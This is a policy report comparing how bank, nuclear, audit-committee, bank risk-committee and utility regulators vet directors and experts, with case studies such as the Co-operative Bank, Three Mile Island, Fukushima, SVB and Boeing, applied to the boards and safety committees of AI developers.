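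The main argument for the reforms is that they would save firms money. The regulators expect savings of around £2 billion over ten years, mainly from scrapping a separate system in which firms certify less senior staff as fit every year. Several firms told the government that the certificate had become a formality. The same could happen if AI developers' boards certified their own competence annually. The firms' complaint is much weaker evidence about whether regulators found problems when they vetted the chairs of risk committees, the closest banking equivalent to the chair of OpenAI's SSC.

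### Why supervisors refuse so few candidates

The ECB received 1,672 individual cases from significant banks in 2025. Two-thirds concerned non-executive directors and a quarter concerned executives. The average case took 113 days, four more than in 2023. The ECB's annual report gives these outcomes for the last two years:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 1,557 | 1,672 |
| Conditions | 55 | 27 |
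| Obligations | 151 | 122 |
| Recommendations | 20 | 4 |
| Conditions, obligations and recommendations as a share of cases | 14.5% | 9.15% |

The ECB had concerns about at least one criterion in 40.85% of its assessments in 2025, most often time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. When the concerns are serious, it can signal that it intends to refuse approval, and the bank then tends to withdraw the candidate. This happened 30 times, in just under 2% of cases. The report does not give a separate count of formal refusals.

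A supervisor that refuses hardly anybody may be deterring bad candidates, or its test may be so weak that almost anyone could pass. Deterrence is plausible because banks know the criteria, so they don't nominate people who would obviously fail, and they prefer to withdraw a doubtful candidate quietly before a decision is recorded. The best evidence of deterrence would be the number of people whom banks considered and dropped, but nobody counts them.

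The other figures suggest that the test has some force, and that a count of formal refusals understates it. Concerns in two-fifths of cases suggest that ECB staff read the files critically, and the 30 withdrawals under pressure are in effect refusals. The resignations during the 2021 reassessments are consistent with this.

The ECB had concerns about roughly 680 candidates, imposed about 150 conditions, obligations and recommendations, and saw 30 withdrawals, which suggests that around 500 candidates passed with no formal requirement. In many cases the bank may have solved the problem during the discussions, for example by getting the candidate to leave another board. The ECB may also have let many marginal candidates through. The share of cases with formal requirements fell by more than a third in a single year, which could likewise reflect either better candidates or softer supervision.

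A supervisor could tell these explanations apart by recording every concern and what resolved it, then checking some years later whether the directors it had only narrowly approved did worse than the rest. A vetting body for AI developers could do this from the start, although it would have very few cases to learn from.

### Paul Flowers and the Co-operative Bank

The best-known failure of bank vetting in the UK involved the Reverend Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former Labour councillor who became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010. He had worked at a bank for about four years as a young man and had then risen through the elected bodies of the Co-operative Group, the customer-owned business that owned the Co-operative Bank.

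The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the regulator at the time, interviewed Flowers and approved him, although it had noticed his lack of experience. It judged the chair and deputy chairs as a team. The bank should have two deputy chairs with backgrounds in finance, while Flowers would contribute his skill at running a board.

In 2013 the bank disclosed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers left. When the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned him that November, he put the bank's total assets at about £3 billion, when they were around £47 billion. Press reports about his drug use followed within days. In 2018 the FCA banned him from the industry because of his conduct, including his misuse of a work phone and email account, rather than any lack of competence.

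In an independent review published in April 2014, Sir Christopher Kelly traced much of the shortfall to property loans the bank took on when it merged with the Britannia Building Society in 2009. He found serious failures of management and governance, and criticised the choice of a chair who knew so little about banking. In a report later that year, the Treasury Committee also criticised the FSA for approving the chair.

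The approval was a mistake. A chair decides how long the board spends on a subject and whether to accept a vague answer from an executive. Someone who is wrong about the bank's size by a factor of fifteen can't do this well. The two deputies could supply knowledge, but they did not run the meetings. This is a reason to apply a stricter test to the chair of an AI developer's safety committee than to its other members.

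It is much less clear that a better-qualified chair would have saved the bank. The bank merged with Britannia before Flowers became chair, and the experienced deputies did not prevent the shortfall. Much of the scandal concerned his private life, which an interview about banking would not have uncovered.

The FSA approved Flowers under an older system, which the current regime replaced in 2016 after inquiries into the financial crisis had found it inadequate. His case is therefore not direct evidence of how the PRA vets chairs today, but it does show how a regulator can identify the right weakness and then accept a remedy that doesn't fix it. The ECB runs the same risk whenever it lets training or experienced colleagues make up for a gap in a candidate's knowledge.

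### What would work for AI developers

Much of the procedure would carry over easily to AI developers. A developer could file a questionnaire, a CV and its own written assessment of a candidate, and a vetting body could check them against separate criteria for reputation, conflicts, time and knowledge. Even if the vetting body never refused anyone, some appointments might improve because the developer would have to explain in writing why, for example, a former finance chief should sit on a safety committee.

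Conditional approval would be particularly useful because most candidates will have an obvious gap. The vetting body could approve a safety researcher on condition that she sells her shares in a competitor. It could approve an experienced director who has never read a model evaluation on condition that he completes technical training before he votes on a release. The UK's experience suggests treating conditional approval as an ordinary outcome that companies can request, so that it does not look like a reprimand.

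The UK's rule on temporary cover would also help. If a safety committee lost its chair shortly before a major release, a four-month assessment could leave it without one during the release. A stand-in could serve while the vetting body considered a permanent candidate, with a deadline so the company couldn't use stand-ins indefinitely.

References from former employers would need more care. Some candidates will have left an AI developer because they disagreed with it about safety, and the developer could use a bad reference to keep them off a competitor's board. References should therefore cover recorded misconduct and leave out opinions about the candidate's judgment.

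The thresholds based on years of experience would work badly for directors of frontier AI developers. Ten years in banking at least exposes a person to the main ways that banks lose money, but few people have ten recent years of senior work on frontier models, and hardly any of them are independent. The vetting body would instead have to examine what candidates know, which takes longer and requires examiners who know the subject.

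Bank supervisors also know the bank well before they assess a candidate. They inspect its books, meet its managers and can see whether the board challenges those managers, so they can judge what a new director would need to add. A body that only vetted AI developers' directors would have little information beyond the company's own description of its board. To make a comparable judgment, it would need access to outside evaluators' reports or a right to question the sitting directors.

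The biggest difference is that a bank needs a licence to operate, and its supervisor can restrict its business or, in an extreme case, withdraw the licence. Most banks therefore drop a candidate after a hint that the ECB is about to refuse approval. A US developer does not need a licence to train or release a model, so it could treat a refusal as advice unless the law gave it some other consequence.

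Making approval a condition of holding the seat may work better than a fine, which would mean little to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Delaware's Court of Chancery can rule on whether a director validly holds office. If a statute or a charter required the vetting body's approval, a stockholder or another director could ask the court to remove someone who had taken a seat without it. This would not require a licensing system for AI, but someone with the right to sue would have to be willing to do so.

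## How nuclear regulators qualify the people who run a plant

Unlike bank supervisors, who begin with the board and the top executives, nuclear regulators begin in the control room, where they set an exact and demanding test for each person. Nuclear requirements become looser further up the organisation and rarely reach individual non-executive directors.

### The control room

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses everyone who operates a reactor's controls and the senior operators who direct them. As of July 2026, eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987) required a written examination and an operating test. Some details may have changed since, because President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale.

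The written examination draws on 14 topics, including reactor theory, heat transfer, emergency systems and the plant's own procedures. Senior operators are tested on seven more, such as the limits in the plant's licence and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. In the operating test, candidates walk through the plant and handle normal and abnormal events, typically on a simulator that copies its control room. The company may write both parts if the NRC approves them, but NRC (1998) explains that its own staff conduct and grade the simulator test and the walk-through because these show most directly how a candidate performs.

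A licence is valid for one plant and lasts six years at most. To keep it active, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that runs for up to two years.

The licensing requirement also limits what unlicensed superiors can do. NRC (1982) told Congress that anyone who makes operating decisions must hold a licence, and that plant managers and company officers therefore have to give directions through a licensed supervisor. An operator who takes orders from an unlicensed person risks losing the licence and being fined or prosecuted. A chief executive with no knowledge of reactors can still set the budget but can't order an operator to keep a reactor running.

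### Plant managers

For managers, the NRC relies mainly on ANSI/ANS-3.1, a standard from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) that sets minimum education and experience for each post. The table gives two examples. The first comes from the NRC's *Clarification of Regulatory Guide 1.8 on Qualification of Radiation Protection Manager*, which concerns an older edition of the standard. The second comes from text that ANS (2022) quoted in answer to an inquiry.

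| Post | Education | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection manager | Bachelor's degree or equivalent | Five years, including three in radiation protection |
| Engineering manager | Bachelor's degree in engineering or a related science | Four years of related work, including one at a nuclear plant and one as a supervisor or manager |

Under the 1971 edition, the manager of a whole station needed ten years of experience. These figures resemble the European Central Bank's thresholds for bank directors and are equally weak evidence of competence.

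ANSI's standard, *Selection, Qualification, and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2014), covers people in the "operating organizations", so it does not apply to the board. The NRC endorses the standard in Regulatory Guide 1.8, but companies may use another method if they can show that it meets the underlying regulations. The current version of the guide, the NRC's *Qualification and Training of Personnel for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), adds that a manager responsible for operations must hold a senior operator's licence at all times.

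The 2019 guide also addresses a problem that a vetting body for AI developers would probably face. NRC inspectors had found plants with unqualified radiation protection managers, some of them "temporary" appointees who had stayed so long they seemed permanent. The NRC now limits temporary appointments of unqualified middle managers to one year. During that year, a qualified person who reports directly to the manager must help with decisions. British regulators accepted a similar arrangement when they let experienced deputies make up for Paul Flowers' lack of banking knowledge at the Co-operative Bank, but set no end date.

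Degree requirements have been more contentious. After the partial meltdown at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in March 1979, the NRC's *Personnel Qualification and Training* (1980), a draft guide, proposed that every shift supervisor have a bachelor's degree with 60 semester hours in subjects such as reactor physics, thermodynamics and control theory. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, had already objected to a degree requirement in February 1980. It warned that graduates would find the daily work unsatisfying and leave, so plants would lose experienced supervisors and become less safe. The NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety also doubted that every supervisor needed a degree and suggested a shorter course designed for reactor operation.

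In 1985 the NRC adopted a policy requiring engineering expertise on each shift. A plant could add a separate technical adviser to the shift or give the role to a senior operator with the right education. This let experienced supervisors keep their jobs while ensuring that someone on duty could analyse an unfamiliar fault. A board could similarly rely on one member who can read a model evaluation, as long as that member attends when the board decides on a release.

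### Why the NRC did not license managers

In June 1980 Congress told the NRC to study whether it should license plant managers and the senior company officers responsible for reactors. This is the closest the United States has come to vetting nuclear managers the way regulators vet senior bankers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a consulting firm conducted 68 interviews for the study, which covered the plant manager and the levels of management just above and below.

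The interviewees broadly agreed that a manager's licence modelled on the senior operator's would be undesirable and probably harmful to safety. They could list the technical knowledge each post needed, but many doubted that anyone could measure managerial ability objectively. The interviewees strongly opposed written tests and preferred an industry-run scheme to certify a company's programme for developing managers. The researchers added that a manager's technical duties usually shrink as managerial duties grow.

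NRC staff also asked other federal agencies for precedents and found none that licensed people for managerial ability. The Coast Guard came closest with its examinations for ships' masters, but these covered seamanship, marine law and firefighting, although a master's job is mainly administrative and managerial. The Navy gave future commanders of nuclear submarines much harder tests, including a seven-and-a-half-hour final written examination and an oral examination on reactor safety. Unlike company directors, however, these officers would command the reactor in person.

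The staff recommended against licensing managers, but Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the plant manager should hold a licence because the job carried more responsibility than any other at the plant.

The study is weak evidence that licensing would have failed. Utilities and the institute they had set up to raise operating standards supplied 35 of the 68 interviews, so many interviewees would have had to take the test or work with people who did. Nobody compared plants whose managers had held operator licences with plants whose managers had not. The 18 interviews with NRC inspection staff deserve more weight because inspectors had less to lose, and they also leaned towards certification over licensing. The study's argument about measurement is its most persuasive part, and it applies even more strongly to directors, whose work is largely questioning managers.

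### The company as a whole

The NRC must also find that the company applying for an operating licence is technically qualified to run the plant, and it makes a similar finding before a licence passes to a new owner or operator. NRC staff look at how the company organises its nuclear work, who will support the plant from headquarters and whether the key people have enough experience. In July 2025 the NRC approved a licence transfer that would allow a subsidiary of Holtec to operate the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. Holtec had never run a power reactor, so the NRC could not use the company's operating record to judge its competence.

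The NRC's standard technical specifications, the model for the operating limits in each plant's licence, make a specified corporate officer responsible for the plant's overall nuclear safety, but they don't require that officer to pass an examination.

An applicant must give the names, addresses and citizenship of its directors because US law restricts foreign control of reactors. The NRC therefore examines boards when it has concerns about who controls a company, but its application rules do not require applicants to describe what each director knows about nuclear safety.

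The UK goes further towards the board without setting an examination for directors. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to a nuclear site licence, and three of them deal with competence:

- Condition 12 allows only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to do work that may affect safety. The company assesses them, but ONR can declare a person who controls or supervises operations unfit, and the company must then end that appointment.
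- Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of them independent of the company's operations. The company must send ONR each member's qualifications and experience, and ONR can reject a member. If the company intends to reject the committee's advice, it has to tell ONR why.
- Condition 36 requires enough money and staff to operate safely and makes the company assess any reorganisation that could affect safety before going ahead.

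In its guidance, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats directors' leadership as part of the company's capability. ONR expects the board to understand the hazards and to get nuclear safety advice from people independent of the managers who run the plant. It can challenge a company whose board falls short, but it does not approve individual directors, whereas the UK's banking regulators approve the chair of a bank.

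Condition 13 would suit AI developers well. Members of the safety committee only advise the company and do not have to sit on its board, so it can recruit specialists who have no interest in accounts or executive pay. The company makes the final decision, but it must explain to ONR any rejection of the committee's advice, which gives that advice some force. An AI developer could create such a committee now, but without a regulator it would need someone else to receive the explanations, such as an outside evaluator or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

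ONR also checks that a licensee really controls its own site. It delayed the licence for the planned Sizewell C power station, partly because the investors had not settled their shareholders' agreement, and granted it in May 2024. A regulator of Google DeepMind or xAI would have reason to make a similar check, because the parent company can replace the people who run the AI business.

### A named person in Finland and Germany

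Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 requires a company to appoint a "responsible manager" and a deputy for each of its nuclear facilities. The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) must approve anyone who holds the post. The responsible manager has to ensure that the facility follows the rules on safety, security and emergency preparedness, and the company must give the manager the authority and resources to do this. The company itself remains responsible for safety.

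This model gives the regulator one person to assess in depth and to call when something goes wrong. The company also has a harder time replacing a troublesome manager with a compliant one, because STUK has to approve the successor. A head of safety at a US AI developer has no comparable protection.

Germany closed its last three power reactors in April 2023, but its Atomic Energy Act shows another way to write the rule. Under section 7, the authorities could license a plant only if they had no reason to doubt the reliability of the applicant and of the people responsible for building, managing and supervising it, and if those people had the necessary technical knowledge. The reliability requirement resembles the character part of a fit-and-proper test. If several people manage a licensed company, Germany's radiation protection law also requires the company to tell the authorities which of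 them carries out the duties of the person responsible for radiation protection. The others keep their overall responsibility.

German companies commonly have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board that appoints and oversees them. These rules are aimed at the executives. The duty to name a responsible person does not extend to the supervisory board, whose work is closest to that of non-executive directors at an AI developer.

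### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

According to the NRC, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and blamed both the NRC and Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant. The commission also concluded that the company did not have enough knowledge, expertise or staff to operate or maintain the plant properly. Better operator examinations could address only some of these problems.

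Before the plant's undamaged reactor could restart, the NRC held long hearings on the company's management as well as its technical staff. The hearings grew longer after investigators discovered that operators had cheated on licence examinations in 1981, and the reactor did not restart until October 1985. Even a good examination is unreliable if the company lets people cheat, so the NRC had to judge the company's honesty separately.

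The evidence from Fukushima is less favourable to expertise requirements, because the executive who decided how to respond to an estimate of the tsunami risk had technical training. In 2008 a study for the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, estimated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far higher than the plant was prepared for. Sakae Muto, a nuclear engineer and senior executive, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method before the company built defences. A tsunami of roughly the estimated height struck in March 2011 and led to three meltdowns. Japanese courts acquitted Muto of criminal negligence, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2025.

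In 2012, an independent commission created by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa called the Fukushima accident man-made. It blamed the way TEPCO and its regulators worked together, rather than the competence of any one person. The regulators knew less than the company and had come to share its interest in avoiding costly new rules. TEPCO later set up a nuclear safety oversight office that reported to its board and recruited a British specialist to lead it. The office gave the directors a source of information outside the nuclear division, which had controlled most of what they heard.

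When TEPCO applied to restart two reactors at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority had to decide whether the company was fit to run reactors again. In 2017 the regulator questioned TEPCO's president, Tomoaki Kobayakawa, who had made his career in sales, and its chair, Takashi Kawamura, who had run the manufacturer Hitachi. It mainly wanted to know whether they would take responsibility for safety and put it ahead of profit. It accepted TEPCO's answers on condition that the company wrote its promises into the plant's legally binding safety rules.

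The promises did not prevent serious security failures. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the central control room, and inspectors later found that much of the plant's intruder detection equipment had not worked properly. The regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant in April 2021 and lifted the ban in December 2023, after further inspections and another review of the company's fitness. The regulator had learned in the 2017 interviews what the president intended, but it needed inspections to find out what the staff did. A vetting body that relied on interviews with an AI developer's directors would likewise learn what they intended but not what their staff did.

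### Directors or a responsible executive

Nuclear practice better supports qualifying a named executive and the organisation than qualifying directors. Over decades that included two major accidents, regulators in several countries chose to examine operators, set standards for managers and judge the company as a whole, rather than extend personal technical tests to boards. Muto's case suggests that a technically trained leader can still make a decision that looks terrible afterwards, and the Kurokawa commission's findings point to problems in the organisation.

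On this reading, a law for AI developers would start with the executive who approves model releases. The company would have to name that executive, the vetting body would have a say in the appointment, and no one else could override that executive's refusal to release a model. The vetting body would also check whether the safety team had enough staff and computing power, and whether the team's findings reached the board.

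Nuclear directors need less expertise because other people check the plant. NRC inspectors work at each site, licensed operators can refuse an unlicensed person's orders, and the regulator can shut the reactor down. US AI developers have no equivalent set of protections. Their boards may be the only people outside management who can stop a release, so a board that cannot understand the test results is a more serious weakness than it would be at a nuclear company. An executive whom the chief executive can dismiss does not make up for that weakness.

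The NRC's rule about operating decisions applies to whoever makes the decision, whatever their title, so it also supports requiring technical competence of some directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release that management wants and that has passed the company's own thresholds. A member who votes on such a halt is doing work closer to a senior operator's than to a utility director's, and could reasonably be held to that requirement. The argument does not extend to directors who only appoint the chief executive and approve the budget.

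The operators' examination would be hard to copy. Its list of topics dates from 1987 and still works because reactors change slowly and regulators know which actions keep them safe. Nuclear companies have kept even older standards in use, and the American Nuclear Society answered a question from the US company Entergy about the 1978 edition of one long after withdrawing it. Candidates can also practise responding to an accident on a simulator that behaves like the real plant. AI developers replace their models within months and often discover what a new one can do only by testing it, so an examination for their directors would have to be much less specific and revised often.

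The Finnish rule is probably the best one to borrow first. A regulator or other outside body would approve the executive responsible for safety and any successor. This requires only one qualified person per company, so it is much easier to meet than a requirement for an expert board. A technical requirement for directors would then make most sense for members of a committee that can stop a release by itself, because they would have to decide whether that executive was right.

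## Board seats reserved for experts in audit, risk and safety

Legislators can require an AI developer to reserve one board seat for someone with specified expertise, instead of having a regulator approve every director. US law already has this requirement, or a similar one, for the audit committees of listed companies, the risk committees of large banks and the safety committees of California's electric utilities. Boeing made a similar commitment when it settled a lawsuit over the 737 MAX. The company can still choose the rest of its board, and can often decide who counts as an expert, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on how expertise is defined.

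| | Expertise | Who decides whether a director has it | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit committee of a listed company | Five attributes, mostly about accounting | The board | The company publishes its reasons |
| Risk committee of a large bank | Experience managing the risks of large financial firms | The board, under Federal Reserve supervision | The supervisor can demand a correction |
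| Boeing's board | Aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight | The board | Stockholders can return to court |
| Safety committee of a California utility | "Relevant safety experience" | A state agency, every year | The utility loses protection from the cost of fires |

### The financial expert on the audit committee

An audit committee oversees a company's accounts and its outside auditor. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 407, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7265*, requires each listed company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert, "and if not, the reasons therefor", so a company can comply without having one.

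Congress left the definition to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies. In October 2002 the SEC proposed one that few people except accountants, auditors and finance chiefs could meet. It drew more comments than any other part of the proposed rules, and most of the people who commented on it thought it was too restrictive. Small companies might not find anyone who qualified, and some companies complained that nobody on their audit committees, which they considered exemplary, would qualify.

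In its final rule, SEC (2003) kept five attributes and still required one person to have all of them, but it loosened three.

| Subject | Proposed in 2002 | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting principles and financial statements | Understanding | Understanding |
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience applying the principles to items like the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
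| Financial statements of comparable complexity | Experience preparing or auditing them | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating them, or actively supervising someone who does |
| Internal controls over financial reporting | Experience | Understanding |
| The audit committee's functions | Understanding | Understanding |

A candidate can acquire these attributes by working in accounting or auditing, by supervising people who do, by assessing companies' or accountants' performance, or through "other relevant experience". The definition has barely changed since, as eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance* shows. In *Audit Committee Financial Expert Casts a Wide Net*, the law firm Perkins Coie tells companies that investment bankers, venture investors and stock analysts may qualify.

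The SEC had a reasonable argument for widening the definition. Bankers and analysts read accounts sceptically for a living, and a committee member needs to ask good questions more than to prepare a balance sheet. The SEC also dropped a requirement for experience with the company's particular kind of estimates. In a specialised industry such as insurance, so few people might have this experience that companies would have to recruit someone tied to a competitor, and AI developers would face the same problem.

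The SEC also tried to set a limit by explaining that "active supervision" meant taking part in the accounting work at a senior level, and by warning companies not to presume that a chief executive qualified. But the rule itself includes the phrase "other relevant experience", while this warning is in the explanation that accompanied it.

Some directors feared that a named expert would be the first person investors sued, so the SEC added a safe harbour. It provides that being named an expert does not increase a director's duties or liability, or reduce anyone else's. Expertise itself can still add to a director's legal risk. In a 2004 case about the buyout of Emerging Communications, the Delaware Court of Chancery held a director liable partly because, given his background in finance, he should have known that the price was unfair. A safety researcher who voted for a dangerous release might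 face a similar argument, so a state that created an expert seat for AI would need to decide how its own courts should treat the expert.

### Whom companies named

Companies complied quickly. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) reports that 91% of S&P 500 boards identified a financial expert in 2004, up from 21% in 2003. The number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Part of the increase occurred because the requirement only took effect during 2003. Some boards also recruited new directors, and nearly half of the experts new to audit committees in 2004 were also new to the board.

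Other companies gave the expert label to directors they already had. In a PwC study of 250 large companies, cited by Governance Intelligence, 13% named every member of the audit committee as an expert. Nearly two-thirds of the committee members in a KPMG survey saw a danger that colleagues would defer to a single designated expert. Naming several experts may at least reduce that danger.

*Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2006) reviews the biographies of 317 experts whom companies named in the first year. About half, 160, had worked in accounting or finance roles such as chief financial officer or controller. Another 129 were current or former senior executives in non-financial posts, such as chief executive or chief operating officer. The SEC had said companies should not presume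 that such executives qualify. Some companies reported having no expert even though they had committee members with much the same backgrounds as people whom other companies called experts.

An AI developer with listed shares has to name a financial expert on its audit committee in its annual reports or explain why it has none. Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director and former chief financial officer of Microsoft, would probably meet even the stricter definition of a financial expert that the SEC abandoned. He also sits on the board's safety and risk committee, but no rule requires a similar disclosure about experts on that committee. The SEC considered a comparable disclosure for cybersecurity expertise and dropped it.

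### Does the narrower definition pick better directors?

DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, tested the two definitions against share prices. They studied 702 new outside directors whom companies assigned to audit committees before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. They measured how much each company's share price moved in the three days around the announcement, after adjusting for the movement expected from the market. Prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert, but there was no reaction to financial experts from outside accounting.

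The result suggests that investors saw value in the narrow definition and none in what the SEC added to it. However, it shows only what investors expected, and they can be wrong about what a director will do. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had relatively strong governance, perhaps because an expert's questions have more effect on a board willing to act on the answers.

Managers can make profits look better or smoother by adjusting when they record revenue and costs. Carcello and colleagues estimated how large these adjustments should normally be at 283 companies and measured the excess. Companies with an accounting expert had a smaller excess. Non-accounting experts as a group made no detectable difference, but when the researchers split the group, the bankers, investors, consultants and others who were not senior executives were also associated with a smaller excess.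 That last result is fragile because only 28 of the 317 experts were in this category.

Carcello and colleagues note that the share-price study, by DeFond and colleagues, defined a non-accounting expert as a chief executive or president of a company. The lack of a share-price reaction is therefore weak evidence about analysts or bankers. Together, the two studies support the SEC's decision to admit people who evaluate accounts, but count against admitting people who have only run a company that produces them.

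An older study gives more support to a broad definition. *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments* (2004) examined 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001 and found that share prices rose when the new member had financial expertise, including under an alternative definition of expertise. The companies were mostly small Nasdaq firms that chose to announce the appointment, presumably because they expected investors to like it.

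Companies may not use the freedom of a broad definition to find the best person. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, find that companies with powerful chief executives are less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. Several frontier AI developers have very powerful chief executives. A definition loose enough to let a company choose a candidate it is comfortable with would probably have the least effect at the companies with the weakest oversight.

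### The risk expert at a large bank

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley by requiring a large bank's risk committee to include at least one person with experience of managing the risks of "large, complex firms". The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014) implemented the section by amending Regulation YY.

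The Federal Reserve's rule for the largest US banks requires experience with "large, complex financial firms" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023), but the corresponding rule for foreign banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets omits the word "financial" (eCFR). A former head of risk at an airline could therefore fill the reserved seat at such a foreign bank but not at one of the largest US banks.

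Neither version specifies how many years of experience are enough or whether the person must have done the job well. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank regulator, proposed a similar seat in 2023 for banks with at least $10 billion in assets, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. It would have required experience suited to the bank's size, complexity and risks. Bank Director's *What's a Risk Expert?* found this wording vague too, and added that few large banks have directors with specific skills in risk management. If that is right, either banks have been satisfying Regulation YY with directors who have limited experience, or the magazine defines an expert more strictly than the rule does.

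By the time it failed in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank had grown large enough for the stricter wording to apply. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. When depositors noticed, they withdrew $42 billion in a day. In the letter introducing its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) said that senior managers had failed to handle basic risks, the board had failed to hold them accountable, and its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

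In 2022 the bank's own risk model showed that it was over its limit for interest rate risk. Management changed an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds. An AI developer could similarly revise a dangerous-capability test after an AI model failed it. The revision might be justified, but somebody on the committee has to be able to ask whether the AI model has become safer or only the test has changed.

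Regulation YY also requires the committee to review reports from the chief risk officer at least quarterly, but the bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. An expert director would have had less information, though the vacancy was an obvious warning.

Outside supervision was also weak. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, supervisors wrote to the bank in 2020 that its independent risk function was immature and lacked authority, tools and resources, but they left its management rating at "satisfactory". Supervisors who tolerate an inadequate risk department are unlikely to object that one director has too little experience.

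It is hard to say how much a stronger expert would have helped. Bank risk managers learn about interest rate risk early, so a capable specialist who received the figures should have spotted the problem. But the chief executive and finance chief were experienced bankers and should have spotted it too. The failure is clearer evidence that a board may not challenge management even when a regulator requires a seat for an expert and supervises the bank.

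One response is to use a stricter definition and reserve more seats. GARP (2024), a professional association that certifies risk managers, published a proposal to require direct experience of bank risk management, with separate members for credit, operational, technology and market risk. These requirements would benefit GARP's members, which is a reason for some caution. The proposal would also ban former regulators from bank boards to avoid conflicts of interest. That ban would suit AI poorly because government testing bodies employ some of the few people who have examined several companies' models without working for any of them.

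### Boeing after the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight control system that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed, citing *Marchand v. Barnhill*, because the complaint alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it.

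The parties settled two months later, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight, and to have at least three such directors. It also agreed to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do safety work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and to keep the posts of chair and chief executive separate.

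Boeing had little trouble complying. It had already recruited David Joyce, who used to run General Electric's jet engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general and airline pilot. In June 2022 it added David Gitlin, a former head of the aircraft parts maker Collins Aerospace.

However, the board that oversaw the MAX might also have met the requirement. Its members at the time of the crashes included Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and an aerospace engineer; Lawrence Kellner, a former chief executive of Continental Airlines; and Arthur Collins, who had run the medical device maker Medtronic and could claim experience of product safety oversight. The settlement joins its three fields with "or", so a board can comply without anyone who has worked on the safety of aircraft design. The complaint was about what the directors discussed. The commitment on expertise did not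 address that, though the new reporting duties and the ombudsperson came closer to doing so.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that workers had removed four bolts at the factory and not put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers. In February 2024 an expert group that Congress had ordered after the earlier 737 MAX crashes reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees on safety culture, and found that some employees feared retaliation for raising concerns.

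No director could have noticed four missing bolts, but a safety committee could have learned that the factory was moving aircraft along the line with work unfinished, if the people who knew had been willing to say so and their reports had reached the board. The accident is therefore weak evidence against expert directors, and somewhat stronger evidence that a company can appoint experts to its board without fixing the reporting channels they depend on.

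### PG&E and California's safety certificate

California linked financial benefits for utilities to expertise on their boards. In November 2018, a worn part on a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. In July 2019, the state passed AB 1054, which created a fund to pay claims from fires that utilities cause and offered utilities an annual safety certificate.

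A utility qualifies for the certificate only if it has a board safety committee "composed of members with relevant safety experience". It also needs an approved fire-prevention plan, executive pay that depends on safety, and regular board-level safety reporting to the state. If a certified utility causes a fire, it gets the benefit of the doubt when regulators decide whether customers or investors bear the cost, and the law caps what it may have to repay the fund. Losing the certificate could cost a utility billions of dollars, a much stronger incentive than having to publish an explanation.

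PG&E emerged from bankruptcy in July 2020 with a mostly new board. Directors with relevant experience included Craig Fugate, a former head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and Cheryl Campbell, who had managed gas operations and safety at another utility.

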